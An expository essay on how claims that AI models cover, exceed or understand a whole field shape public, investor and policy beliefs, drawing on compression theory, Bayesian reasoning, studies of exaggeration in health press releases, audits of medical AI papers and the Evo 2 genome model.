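# How claims that an AI model captures a whole field affect public, investor and policy beliefs

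## What these claims say and how they could change beliefs

A whole-domain claim is a statement that an AI model covers, contains or masters an entire field or body of material, such as all of biology or the whole internet. Companies, universities and research institutes make such claims in press releases, blog posts and paper abstracts when they release a model. Many of the people who read them, including journalists and their readers, investors, legislators and judges, will never test the model, so their beliefs about it may depend largely on how its makers describe it. Some may overestimate the model because of a claim, and others may underestimate it because they have learned to distrust claims of this kind.

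Whole-domain claims come in three forms. A coverage claim is that developers trained a model on all of something, or that the model contains or has compressed all of it. For example, Conklin writes in *I am, myself, a lossy compression* that large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, "are trained on the entire internet". A scale claim is that a model is the largest of its kind, as when the Arc Institute announced its genome model Evo 2 as the largest AI model in biology. A comprehension claim is that a model understands, knows or thinks in the terms of a subject. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* writer who found that the game-playing program AlphaZero "seemed to express insight".

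A single announcement can claim that a model has taken in everything, is bigger than any other, and understands its subject. None of these claims implies another, but readers can easily assume that a model that fits the first two descriptions must also fit the third. Each claim also has a technical meaning much narrower than its everyday one.

Exaggeration also differs from hype. Exaggeration is a statement stronger than the one in the research paper it reports, so readers can find it by comparing the two. Hype is public promotion that raises expectations above what the evidence supports, so finding it requires judging the evidence. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) applies the term "AI hype" to any performance claim, capability narrative or system description that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. A press release is hype without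 exaggeration if it accurately repeats an overblown paper, and exaggeration without hype if it drops the "may" from a paper's claim but other evidence supports the stronger version. A paper's title can also make a stronger claim than its text. The best-known paper on chain-of-thought prompting, a method of getting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, says in its title that the method "elicits reasoning", but LaCroix and colleagues point out that the text leaves open whether the network is reasoning at all.

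### Compression

Lossless compression, as in a zip file, encodes redundant data more briefly, and the user can recover every byte. Lossy compression permanently discards some of the data. Conklin's example is a phone photo that would take about 25 megabytes as a raw bitmap but takes about 3 as a JPEG. The JPEG loses some colour detail, but few people would notice. Both ideas apply to language models, but they support quite different claims.

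The lossless sense comes from prediction. A language model reads a text piece by piece (the pieces, words or parts of words, are tokens) and assigns a probability to each possible next one. If it gave probability *p* to the token that in fact came next, an ideal code needs −log₂ *p* bits to record that token. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit and a token with probability 1/8 costs three. Over a whole text the cost is

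L = −Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. He (2026), in *tufazip*, notes that doubling the probability of the right token saves exactly one bit. The average cost per token is the cross-entropy loss, which developers minimise during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. For this reason Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as explicitly optimising a model's ability to encode data in few bits. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as a number of equally likely choices: an average of three bits per token is a perplexity of 2³, or 8. Lower perplexity therefore means better prediction and tighter compression at once.

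He's own project shows what it takes to turn a good predictor into a compressed file. It reduced one billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105,388,353 bytes, a little over a tenth. That total includes the decoder, because the benchmark he entered counts it. A large model can predict the text very well and still lose if its parameters take up more space than its predictions save. The project avoided this by including only 4.33 megabytes of pretrained weights and having a larger network keep learning as it worked through the file. The decoder repeats the same learning in the same order to recover every byte. It needs the compressed text to do this, and a developer who releases only a trained model has not released that text.

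Developers also usually measure perplexity on material outside the model's training data. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published figures come from a collection of its internal source code, and puts the logarithm of GPT-3.5's perplexity at about 0.99. Such a figure measures how well a model predicts new text of one kind, not how much of its training data could be extracted.

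Training a language model is closer to making a JPEG. Conklin puts the raw training text at tens of terabytes and the finished model at gigabytes, so training has to discard most of the detail. The value of a claim of compression therefore depends on which data were the source and what training discarded. Conklin calls the question of the source "surprisingly slippery", even though the internet is the obvious answer. The internet over-represents certain languages, communities, topics and periods, and is at best a biased sample of what people know. The text a model sees is also less than the whole internet, which contradicts the essay's own statement about "the entire internet".

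The source matters because a lossy compression method keeps what was useful for the data its designers had in mind. MP3 drops frequencies that humans cannot hear, so an MP3 of a dog whistle would probably lose the whistle. Similarly, a model of "all biology" could lose whatever matters only in organisms that few people have studied. Conklin's table of what compression methods discard lists inaudible frequencies for MP3, subtle colour variations for JPEG and a question mark for language models. In principle, pretraining keeps whatever helps to predict the next token, and later training shifts the balance towards whatever helps to produce answers that people prefer.

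Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, the research paper behind that essay, put numbers on the idea. They estimated how much a model's internal representations retain about the preceding text, which they call complexity, and how much they retain about the text that follows, which they call expressivity. Their measure of optimal compression is the ratio

optimality = expressivity / complexity.

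A ratio near 1 means that nearly everything the model retains helps with prediction, whether it retains a lot or a little. One of their figures is titled "LLMs Learn an Optimal Compression of the Internet", which a lay reader could easily take to mean that the model contains the whole internet. The figure's estimates come from 10,000 samples of C4, a broad crawl of the web, each at most 512 tokens long. The researchers say explicitly that they do not claim to have measured the model's true distribution, only a quantity useful for comparing models on the same data.

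Across 47 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), the optimality ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks, while expressivity alone had almost none, at 0.08. The ratio predicted results in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge but not in following instructions. The amount of information about human preferences in a model was a better predictor overall, with a correlation of 0.76. Models that compress more efficiently therefore tend to score higher, but the relationship is loose, and which information they keep also matters.

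Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that progress in training better compressors is key to understanding advances in AI, and proposed perplexity as a shared measure for the industry. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that perplexity is an excellent research tool but does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good answers. The omission is large, because two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but ability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) observed in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A Chinese report by 凤凰网科技 (2026), *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够*, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 on the same scale, which is an internal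 Anthropic measure.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of the gap more generally. Among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, scores on an index of many benchmarks still rose over time, at about half the rate (95% interval 35% to 75%) seen at the open-weight frontier. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

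Perplexity also depends on the test data and on how a developer splits text into tokens, so figures from different developers are hard to compare. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). He also notes that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A technical measure can lead people to underestimate models as well as overestimate them. Someone who judged by compression alone would have concluded that OpenAI's models had barely improved in that time, when they had gained a great deal from later training.

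### Size

"Largest" can refer to a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), its training data (usually counted in tokens), or the computing power used to train it (counted in arithmetic operations). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens thus takes about 6 × 10²³ operations, and so does a model with 10 billion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens. The first has ten times the parameters and the second has ten times the training data, so either maker could call its model the larger one.

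Parameter count matters most in small models. Conklin and colleagues followed three sizes of the open model OLMo2 through training. The versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters approached the limit of optimal compression, while the version with 1 billion moved away from it. Above some threshold, parameter count is a weaker guide. Don't Worry About the Vase treats GPT-4.5 as the only OpenAI model between 2023 and late 2025 whose progress came from being larger, yet GPT-4.5 scored below o3. The amount of training data is hard to judge on its own because developers select and weight what they use. Conklin and colleagues think differences in data and training recipes probably explain why each model compresses differently.

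Computing power combines the other two and is probably the best rough guide of the three, but better methods keep reducing how much of it a developer needs to reach the same ability. The research group Epoch AI uses statistics to separate the effects of computing power and better methods. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that people tend to overestimate the computation behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including ones that advanced the state of the art, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The presence or absence of a true scale claim is therefore weak evidence of whether a model is the most able.

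### Understanding

Of the three kinds of claim, the comprehension claim leaves the most room for disagreement. At its narrowest, "understands" means that a model does well on a test. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, was the standard example for years. Guessing scores 25%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The newsletter also reports that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. The rise is real and large, but near the ceiling the test no longer distinguishes between models, and it never tested anything beyond its own questions. Thais uses this case to show where hype begins, arguing that a developer who has measured high accuracy on MMLU should report that and not "language understanding".

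A stronger reading is that the model can handle new cases, including ones unlike its training data. High test scores do not guarantee this. Thais cites a 2019 study by Niven and Kao in which BERT, an early language model, did well on a test of argument comprehension by picking up statistical cues in the questions that had nothing to do with the arguments. The result should not be read as a limit on today's models, but the study's check, removing the shortcut to see whether the score holds up, is still the right one.

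On the strongest reading, the claim means that the model understands as a person does. Philosophers and linguists disagree about what would count as such understanding. One tradition, going back to the philosopher Paul Grice, ties the meaning of an utterance to the speaker's intention to communicate, and on that view fluent output alone doesn't establish that a model understands. LaCroix and colleagues report a range of scholarly opinion on whether language models capture meaning and treat the question as open. It can stay open for most practical purposes. A hospital choosing a diagnostic model, or an investor valuing its maker, mainly needs to know whether the model works on new cases, which can't be determined from a claim that it "understands".

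### How the wording could mislead

The argument that whole-domain claims do harm runs through four premises:

1. Announcements overstate what models can do.
2. Journalists repeat the overstatements.
3. Readers infer abilities from the wording.
4. Those beliefs drive decisions about what to buy, fund, regulate or rule.

Each of these is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence. Losses also compound across steps. If half of an overstatement survives each of the last three steps, only an eighth of it reaches the decision. But an investor or a legislator's aide may skip a step by reading the announcement directly, in which case it hardly matters how journalists reported it.

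An early version of the worry concerned programmers rather than the public. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, attacked "wishful mnemonics", the use of names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL for parts of a program. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later revived the phrase as the name of a common fallacy about AI, as *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding. He thought the researcher was the person most likely to be misled. If he was right, many overstatements are sincere, and a reader who watches for signs of dishonesty will miss them.

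LaCroix and colleagues extend his complaint to the field's public language. They use the term "strategic polysemy" for benefiting from the ambiguity of a word with several related meanings. They are most concerned about a variety they call "glosslighting", in which a speaker uses a technically redefined word, the audience hears the familiar meaning, and the speaker can fall back on the technical one when someone objects. Their examples include "hallucination", "agent" and "alignment". Nobody has to intend the effect, as long as the misreading is foreseeable and conferences, newspapers and investors reward the vivid word. They do not discuss "compressed", but it would fit their account well. To an engineer, it can mean just that a model predicts held-out data in fewer bits, while to most other people it suggests that the model still contains everything in a smaller form.

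Their analysis explains well how such ambiguity could work but gives little evidence of how often it does. They draw on headlines, company statements and technical papers, and they call an anthropomorphic reading (one that credits a machine with human traits) "virtually guaranteed" when the audience is non-experts. But they do not measure what readers infer, so the third premise remains an assumption. How misleading a word is also depends on the gap between its everyday meaning and what the system does, and that gap changes as systems improve. "Reasoning" might overstate what one model does and fairly describe its successor. A critic who keeps treating such words as false will eventually lead people to underestimate what the systems can do.

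Sociologists of expectations treat a promise about a technology more as a tool than as a forecast. It attracts money and allies and sets agendas, which can help to bring about the future it describes. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applies this idea to promises of machines that could do all human intellectual work. Drawing on earlier research, he argues that vague promises outlast narrow ones because their backers can reinterpret them after a disappointment, while narrowly defined technologies recover less easily from failure. Claims that a model captures a whole field are similarly vague. A trial could disprove the claim that a model "detects this cancer in 95% of cases", but it is hard to say what trial could disprove the claim that it "understands biology".

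Belsunces Gonçalves also describes hype as creating a fear of missing out and the impression of a closing window of opportunity. An investor who feels this pressure may buy without believing the claim, because others seem about to buy. A rise in a share price after an announcement would then be poor evidence that anyone had changed their estimate of the model. His paper explains how promises could affect investment, but it is theoretical and works from statements by AI leaders, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

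### How far a claim should move a belief

The rival view is that audiences are not so easily swayed. They know that companies praise their own products, and readers who allow for this may take little from a boast. Such readers can also discount such claims too heavily. Ada Lovelace described this pattern in her 1843 notes on Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, in a passage quoted in Halpern's *No Ghost in the Machine*. She wrote that we first "overrate what we find to be already interesting or remarkable" and then, on finding that we have gone too far, naturally react by undervaluing the true state of the case.

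Driverless cars have followed something like the pattern Lovelace described. Thais recalls that Elon Musk called self-driving almost a solved problem in 2015 and that the head of Nvidia said in 2017 that it was achievable "right now". Both were wrong, and by 2022 a headline said that self-driving cars were going nowhere. In 2024, Thais still did not expect safe and reliable ones in the immediate future. In November 2026, *Fortune* reported that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Lovelace's remark and this one case show that distrust can persist after the facts that justified it have changed, but they don't show how common the second error is.

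Probability theory gives a way to say how much a claim should count. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some ability, and that a maker whose model has it would claim it 90% of the time. What the reader should believe after hearing the claim depends on a third number, the share of makers without the ability who would claim it anyway. If that share is 60%, then

P(ability | claim) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%.

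If only 10% of makers whose models lack the ability would make the claim, the probability that the model has the ability is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the claim is if the model has the ability than if it doesn't. It is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 when 60% of makers whose models lack the ability would make the claim, and 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 when 10% would.

| Makers without the ability who would claim it | Bayes factor of a claim | Belief after a claim | Belief after no claim |
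|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| 10% | 9 | 69% | 3% |

Any error the reader makes comes from misjudging how often makers claim the ability without having it. Someone who assumes 10% when the truth is 60% ends up at 69% and should be at 27%. A cynical reader who assumes 60% when the truth is 10% ends up at 27% and should be at 69%. A reader who assumes that makers claim the ability equally often whether or not they have it (the top row) stays at the starting estimate of 20%. A self-interested claim that everyone would make is no evidence either way, so a reader who lowers an estimate because a company boasted has overcorrected.

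The theories of hype help explain what raises or lowers that third number. The share rises when vague wording and an easy retreat to a technical definition make a false claim less risky. It falls when a claim is specific and checkable, and its maker could be sued or lose their reputation if it is false.

News coverage can also distort this calculation. Suppose the true Bayes factor is 1.5, and a reader sees the press release and then three news stories that repeat it. The stories add no evidence, so the reader's belief should stay at 27%. A reader who treats all four as independent reports will apply the factor of 1.5 four times and arrive at about 56%.

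The calculation also assumes that the reader and the maker have the same ability in mind, which is often untrue when the claim is about comprehension. A maker may say that a model understands chemistry because of its exam score, which is easy to check and which few would invent, while the reader wonders whether the model could plan a new experiment. The same claim could then deserve a Bayes factor of 9 for the ability to pass the exam and one close to 1 for the ability to plan the experiment.

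## From research paper to press release to news story

The argument assumes that announcements overstate findings and that journalists repeat the overstatements. Researchers have studied both premises most closely in health news. Universities usually publicise a health study by issuing a press release about the published paper, so researchers can compare the paper, the release and the news stories to see where a claim became stronger. Most of this work comes from one group at Cardiff University.

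### Exaggeration in health news

For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They looked for advice to change behaviour, causal claims drawn from correlations, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals, cells or simulations.

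Each kind of claim had its own scale. Advice had four levels: none, implicit advice, explicit advice to someone other than the reader (such as doctors), and explicit advice to the reader. The causal scale had seven levels. The lowest two were no statement and a statement that two things are unrelated. The other five, from weakest to strongest, were statements such as wine is "associated with" cancer, is "linked to" it, "might increase" the risk, "can increase" it, and "increases" it. For research on animals or cells, the coders noted whether the writer presented the findings as non-human, implied that they applied to people, or said so explicitly.

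The coders counted a release or story as exaggerated if it scored higher on the scale than the paper. For causal claims, they compared the paper's abstract and discussion with the title and first two sentences of each release or story, where writers normally put the main point. Each set of documents took three to four hours to code. A second coder repeated about a quarter of the work and agreed with the first 91% of the time.

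Sumner and colleagues think their figures for exaggeration are probably too low, because they compared press releases and news stories with the papers, and many papers already overstate their findings.

Of the press releases studied, 40% gave stronger advice than the paper, 33% made a stronger causal claim, and 36% went further in applying non-human research to people. News stories mostly followed the release. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the stories about it did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. Exaggeration was therefore about four and a half times as common after an exaggerated release, although the odds ratio was 20. Multiplying the two rates by the number of stories in each group suggests that about 70% of the stories with exaggerated causal claims followed a release that had already exaggerated.

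Sumner and colleagues hold scientists mostly responsible for exaggeration in science news, because scientists usually help to draft a university's press releases and approve them before they go out. Scientists themselves often blame journalists.

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) extended the group's work to 534 press releases from eight leading journals, including *The Lancet*, *Science* and *Nature*. Exaggeration was less common than in university releases, at 23% for advice and 21% for causal claims. Researchers tend to have less say in a journal's release about their paper than in a university's, so the result counts against the idea that scientists restrain overeager press officers. The group suggests that journals may compete less for attention than universities do.

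*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) covers 348 press releases from the same 20 universities in 2014 and 2015. This time, two people coded everything. The table gives the results of all three studies.

| Releases | Kind of claim | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | Stories that exaggerated after other releases |
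|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Universities, 2011 | Causal | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Universities, 2011 | Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% |
| Journals, 2011 | Causal | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Causal | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Animals to people | 21% | 72% | 9% |

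The result for causal claims is very stable, but the result for advice did not replicate. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the way they defined exaggerated advice is the reason. If a study linked chocolate to less disease and a press officer added a warning not to eat too much of it, they counted the warning as exaggerated advice.

Animal-to-human exaggeration fell from 36% to 21%, probably because most of the universities signed an agreement to be open about animal research. Before that, some press officers had avoided mentioning animals because they did not want to reveal where the laboratories were. At least some of the earlier exaggeration was therefore probably not meant to impress anyone.

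All three studies are correlational. The press officer and the journalist might independently overstate a paper because it is striking, which would produce the same pattern even if the journalist never read the release. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because journalists are known to rely heavily on releases, and the stories reused quotes and facts from them.

Even if the link is entirely causal, more careful releases would improve the news by less than one might expect. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, compared releases from the six months after the first Cardiff paper appeared with releases from the same months a year earlier. Causal overstatements fell from 28% to 13%. In the news they fell from 30% to 20%, a change small enough to be chance. The researchers then worked out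 what to expect if journalists overstate about 70% of the time after an overstated release and 15% of the time otherwise:

before: 0.70 × 28% + 0.15 × 72% ≈ 30%

after: 0.70 × 13% + 0.15 × 87% ≈ 22%

Halving the overstatement in press releases would remove only about a quarter of the overstatement in news stories, because journalists add some of their own. The paper also may not have caused the improvement. The rate was 19% in 2011, so 2014 may just have been a bad year.

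### Whether exaggeration wins coverage

In the 2014 study, press releases that exaggerated were not significantly more likely to make the news, although coverage is an obvious reason to exaggerate and the Cardiff group had expected to find that it worked. Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one story, compared with 50% of the others, and the gaps for advice and animal research were also seven points. Among the journal releases, those with exaggerated advice led to stories less often than the rest (34% against 53%), while those with exaggerated causal claims did so somewhat more often (66% against 49%). The replication found no significant differences.

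Bratton and colleagues conclude that there appears to be no benefit to exaggerating, which is a little stronger than their data allow. In the 2014 and 2016 studies combined, 57 of 95 releases that exaggerated causal claims (60%) got news coverage, compared with 124 of 251 others (49%). That gap could reflect chance or a real advantage. Releases that exaggerated advice had no advantage, with 49% getting coverage compared with 52% of the others. Bratton and colleagues also describe a Dutch study of 129 university releases, in which Schat and colleagues found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, with an interval from just above 1 to about 2.

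The best evidence against a large effect is an experiment, also from the Cardiff group, in which trainee journalists judged the newsworthiness of releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither made a detectable difference. The trainees said they chose mainly by the appeal of the topic and the size of the likely audience. Together, the studies make a large benefit from exaggeration unlikely, but they don't rule out a modest one.

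The evidence on caveats is more reassuring. Sumner and colleagues combined the 996 university and journal releases from 2011 for this analysis because so few had any caveats. Only 14% of those reporting correlational research warned readers about inferring causes. Of the releases with such a caveat, 63% got coverage, compared with 47% of those without. Press officers may add caveats mainly to releases they expect to do well, so the difference does not show that caveats attract journalists, but there is no sign that caveats put them off. Stories were also more likely to include a caveat when the release had one (46%, compared with 10% when it did not), though more than half still left it out.

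### A trial with real press releases

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether changing a release changes the news. Nine UK press offices, belonging to journals, universities and funders, sent them health-related releases just before issuing them, and the researchers assigned each release at random to one of four groups:

- In the first group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, with direct causal language for experiments and words such as "may" for correlational studies.
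- In the second, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect.
- In the third, they suggested both changes.
- In the control group, they suggested only an irrelevant synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

Press officers could accept, edit or reject any suggestion. The trial covered 312 releases and 2,257 news stories.

The effects were small. In the groups where the researchers had tried to align the wording with the evidence, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% in the other groups. The difference was statistically significant and came mostly from the releases assigned to both changes, where the figure was 62%. For the main claims within stories, the shares were nearly the same (62% and 60%). A statement about cause and effect appeared in 15% of stories where the researchers had suggested one and 10% where they had not, a difference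 that could be due to chance.

The trial had trouble detecting any effect because the groups of releases ended up so similar. Many press officers were already writing cautiously, and many turned down the suggestions. In the final versions, 76% of release headlines matched the evidence with the intervention and 70% without it. For main claims, the figures were 91% and 82%. In the resulting news stories, the difference was four points for headlines and two for main claims. The headline figures suggest that most of a change in wording reaches the news, while the main-claim figures suggest that little of it does. The trial was too imprecise to show which is closer to the truth.

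Adams and colleagues found much larger gaps when they sorted the releases by their final content, regardless of assigned group. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release headline did and 32% when it did not. Caveats and similar statements appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one and almost never otherwise. But this comparison loses the benefit of randomisation. The studies or press offices behind cautious releases may differ in other ways, so these figures are no better evidence of cause than those from the earlier studies.

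The trial showed that editing a press release can change the headlines that follow, at least slightly, but it did not establish the size of the effect. The result matters because a newspaper's headlines are usually written by a sub-editor, who is one step further from the release than the reporter. The trial also found no loss of coverage from careful wording, as 55% of releases got into the news whether or not the researchers had tried to align their claims. A small loss remains possible, but press officers have little evidence that writing "may" will keep a story out of the news.

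### From universities to AI companies

None of these studies covered company announcements, and there are good reasons to be careful about applying them to AI. Every press release in the studies reported a peer-reviewed paper, but a company that launches a model may publish no paper, or only one by its own staff. The Cardiff method identifies exaggeration by comparing a release with its paper, so without a paper even extravagant claims would not count as exaggerated.

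The wording also differs. The causal scale, which runs from "associated with" to "increases", would work well enough for a claim that an AI system "may improve" diagnosis, but not for a claim that a model understands biology. A claim about how much of a field a model covers is easier to check, but only if the developer discloses the training data.

Journalists may also treat company press releases differently from university ones. They might copy a university's text because they trust it and discount a company's because it has something to sell. Or they might copy the company's more, because they have no paper to check its claims against. The health studies cannot show which is more common, but they found that journalists followed the release closely even when a paper that would have corrected it was available. Sumner and colleagues attribute this partly to growing pressure on reporters to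 produce more in less time, which is not limited to health news.

### Claims in medical AI papers

Overstated claims may also appear in the paper itself. In a 2020 study, Bratton and colleagues examined 168 papers on correlational research and estimated that 40% already contained causal claims. Several groups have compared the claims in medical AI papers with how the studies were done.

*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the best-known early audit, reviewed 81 non-randomised studies, published up to June 2019, that compared image-reading AI systems with doctors. In 61 of them, the abstract stated that the AI did at least as well as the doctors. But only nine of the 81 studies were prospective, meaning that the researchers planned the test before collecting new cases, and only six took place in a working clinic. The typical comparison group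 had four experts. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be high in 58 studies.

Only nine abstracts mentioned the need for further prospective trials, and none of the 23 that described the AI as superior did so. Seven papers claimed that doctors could start using the system now, but only two of them had tested it prospectively in a real clinic.

Nagendran and colleagues found just two completed randomised trials, with opposite results. One tested a system for diagnosing cataracts in children. Its accuracy was 98% in an earlier non-randomised test but 87% in the trial, where senior consultants reached 99%. The other tested a system that alerts doctors to polyps during a colonoscopy. Doctors using it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 29% of patients, compared with 20% without it. A reader would therefore have been wrong either to believe every abstract or to dismiss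 them all. All of these systems are now old, so the review is evidence about how researchers wrote, not about what AI can do today.

A more recent audit, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025), examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference on medical imaging. The sample included 126 papers on classification (for example, deciding whether a scan shows a disease) and 221 on segmentation (tracing the outline of an organ or tumour). More than 80% of the papers claimed that a new method outperformed existing ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a statistical test to support their conclusions.

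The median lead in accuracy among classification papers was 0.01, and the median test set had 500 images, so a typical new method won by about five images. That lead is stronger evidence of a better method if the two methods agree on nearly every other image than if they often succeed on different ones. The papers rarely reported how often the methods agreed, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it from other data. They then calculated the probability that each winning method was no better than the runner-up.

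That probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and above 30% in 58% and 25%, respectively. The results held up when the researchers varied their assumptions about the overlap. They estimate that confirming a lead of 0.01 would take test sets at least eight to ten times larger than usual.

The audit shows that most of the papers did not do enough to support their claims, not that 86% of the claims are false. A claim with a 10% chance of being false counts towards the 86%, even though it is very probably true. The audit is a reason to have less confidence in the typical paper, but not to assume that its method failed.

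Medical research on large language models has grown a great deal since then, but study designs have mostly not become stronger. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, used language models to help find and classify 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. The other studies used simulated cases or exam-style questions. At least a quarter of all the studies had a sample smaller than 30.

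Models outperformed people in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons, and the result depended heavily on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had. This figure covers models from nearly four years of rapid progress, so it probably understates what the best current ones can do. Unlike Nagendran and colleagues, Chen and colleagues did not score the claims in the papers. Their review shows that there is still little evidence from real care, so models could perform better or worse there than these comparisons suggest.

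### The Evo 2 genome model

Evo 2 is an example of how claims about an AI model can change from one document to another. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, developed this DNA model with the chip company NVIDIA and several universities. It works much like a language model but predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence. Its developers announced it in February 2025 alongside a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed. They also released the model and its training data, so the claims about it are unusually easy to check.

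The preprint *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes its training data as a "representative snapshot of genomes spanning all observed evolution". The data contain more than 8.8 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, archaea (another group of single-celled organisms), eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as plants and animals) and viruses that infect bacteria. Biologists call the first three groups the domains of life, so "all domains of life" in the title is accurate, and would be even if the data covered only a small share of the species in each domain. A reader who does not know the technical meaning could easily take the phrase as a claim to cover all life.

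Calling the data "representative" is also generous. They include only one human genome, the standard reference, so they contain almost nothing about how people differ. The developers gave more weight to DNA in and around genes because an early attempt to train on raw eukaryotic genomes had worked badly. They also left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, to keep people from using the model to design dangerous ones.

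The preprint discloses that last gap and the failures it caused. Evo 2 poorly predicted the DNA of the viruses left out of its training data. Its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and when the researchers tried to generate such proteins with it, the results were essentially random.

Arc Institute's 2025 press release, *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*, gives the size of the training data as "over 100,000 species across the entire tree of life" and, elsewhere, as more than 128,000 genomes. This is a better coverage claim than the preprint's "representative", because a number is easier to check and does not imply that the data are complete.

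The release's claim about scale is less well supported. It calls Evo 2 the largest AI model in biology, but the preprint claims only that it is, to the developers' knowledge, the largest "fully open" language model, meaning they released its code and data as well as the model. Brixi and colleagues list the sizes of several other models for comparison.

| Model | Field | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training operations |
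|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Biology | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| ESM 3 | Biology | 98 billion | 0.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| xTrimo | Biology | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 | Language | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 36 × 10²⁴ |

Of the biology models listed, Evo 2 used the most data and computing power, but two others had more than twice as many parameters. The release also describes Evo 2 as similar in scale to the most powerful language models. That comparison is roughly fair for training data, but training Llama 3.1, Meta's largest model of 2024, took about 16 times as much computing power.

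The claim about understanding changed the most, and the press release clearly exaggerated it. In the preprint, Brixi and colleagues write that composing new biological systems would require a deep understanding of genomes. The release states that Evo 2 has a "deep understanding of biological code", and quotes Patrick Hsu, one of the project's leaders, as saying that the Evo models let machines "read, write, and think in the language of nucleotides".

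If "understanding" means handling new cases, the claim has some support. Evo 2 learned without labels that some organisms use different DNA signals to mark the end of a gene's protein-coding sequence. Researchers also used its internal features to find the parts of genes in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the model's training data. When predicting which human mutations cause disease, Evo 2 beat the other models tested for mutations in DNA that does not code for proteins, but its two versions came fourth and fifth for single-letter changes in protein-coding DNA. The model's abilities are broad and useful but uneven, and the phrase "deep understanding" does not indicate where they are weak.

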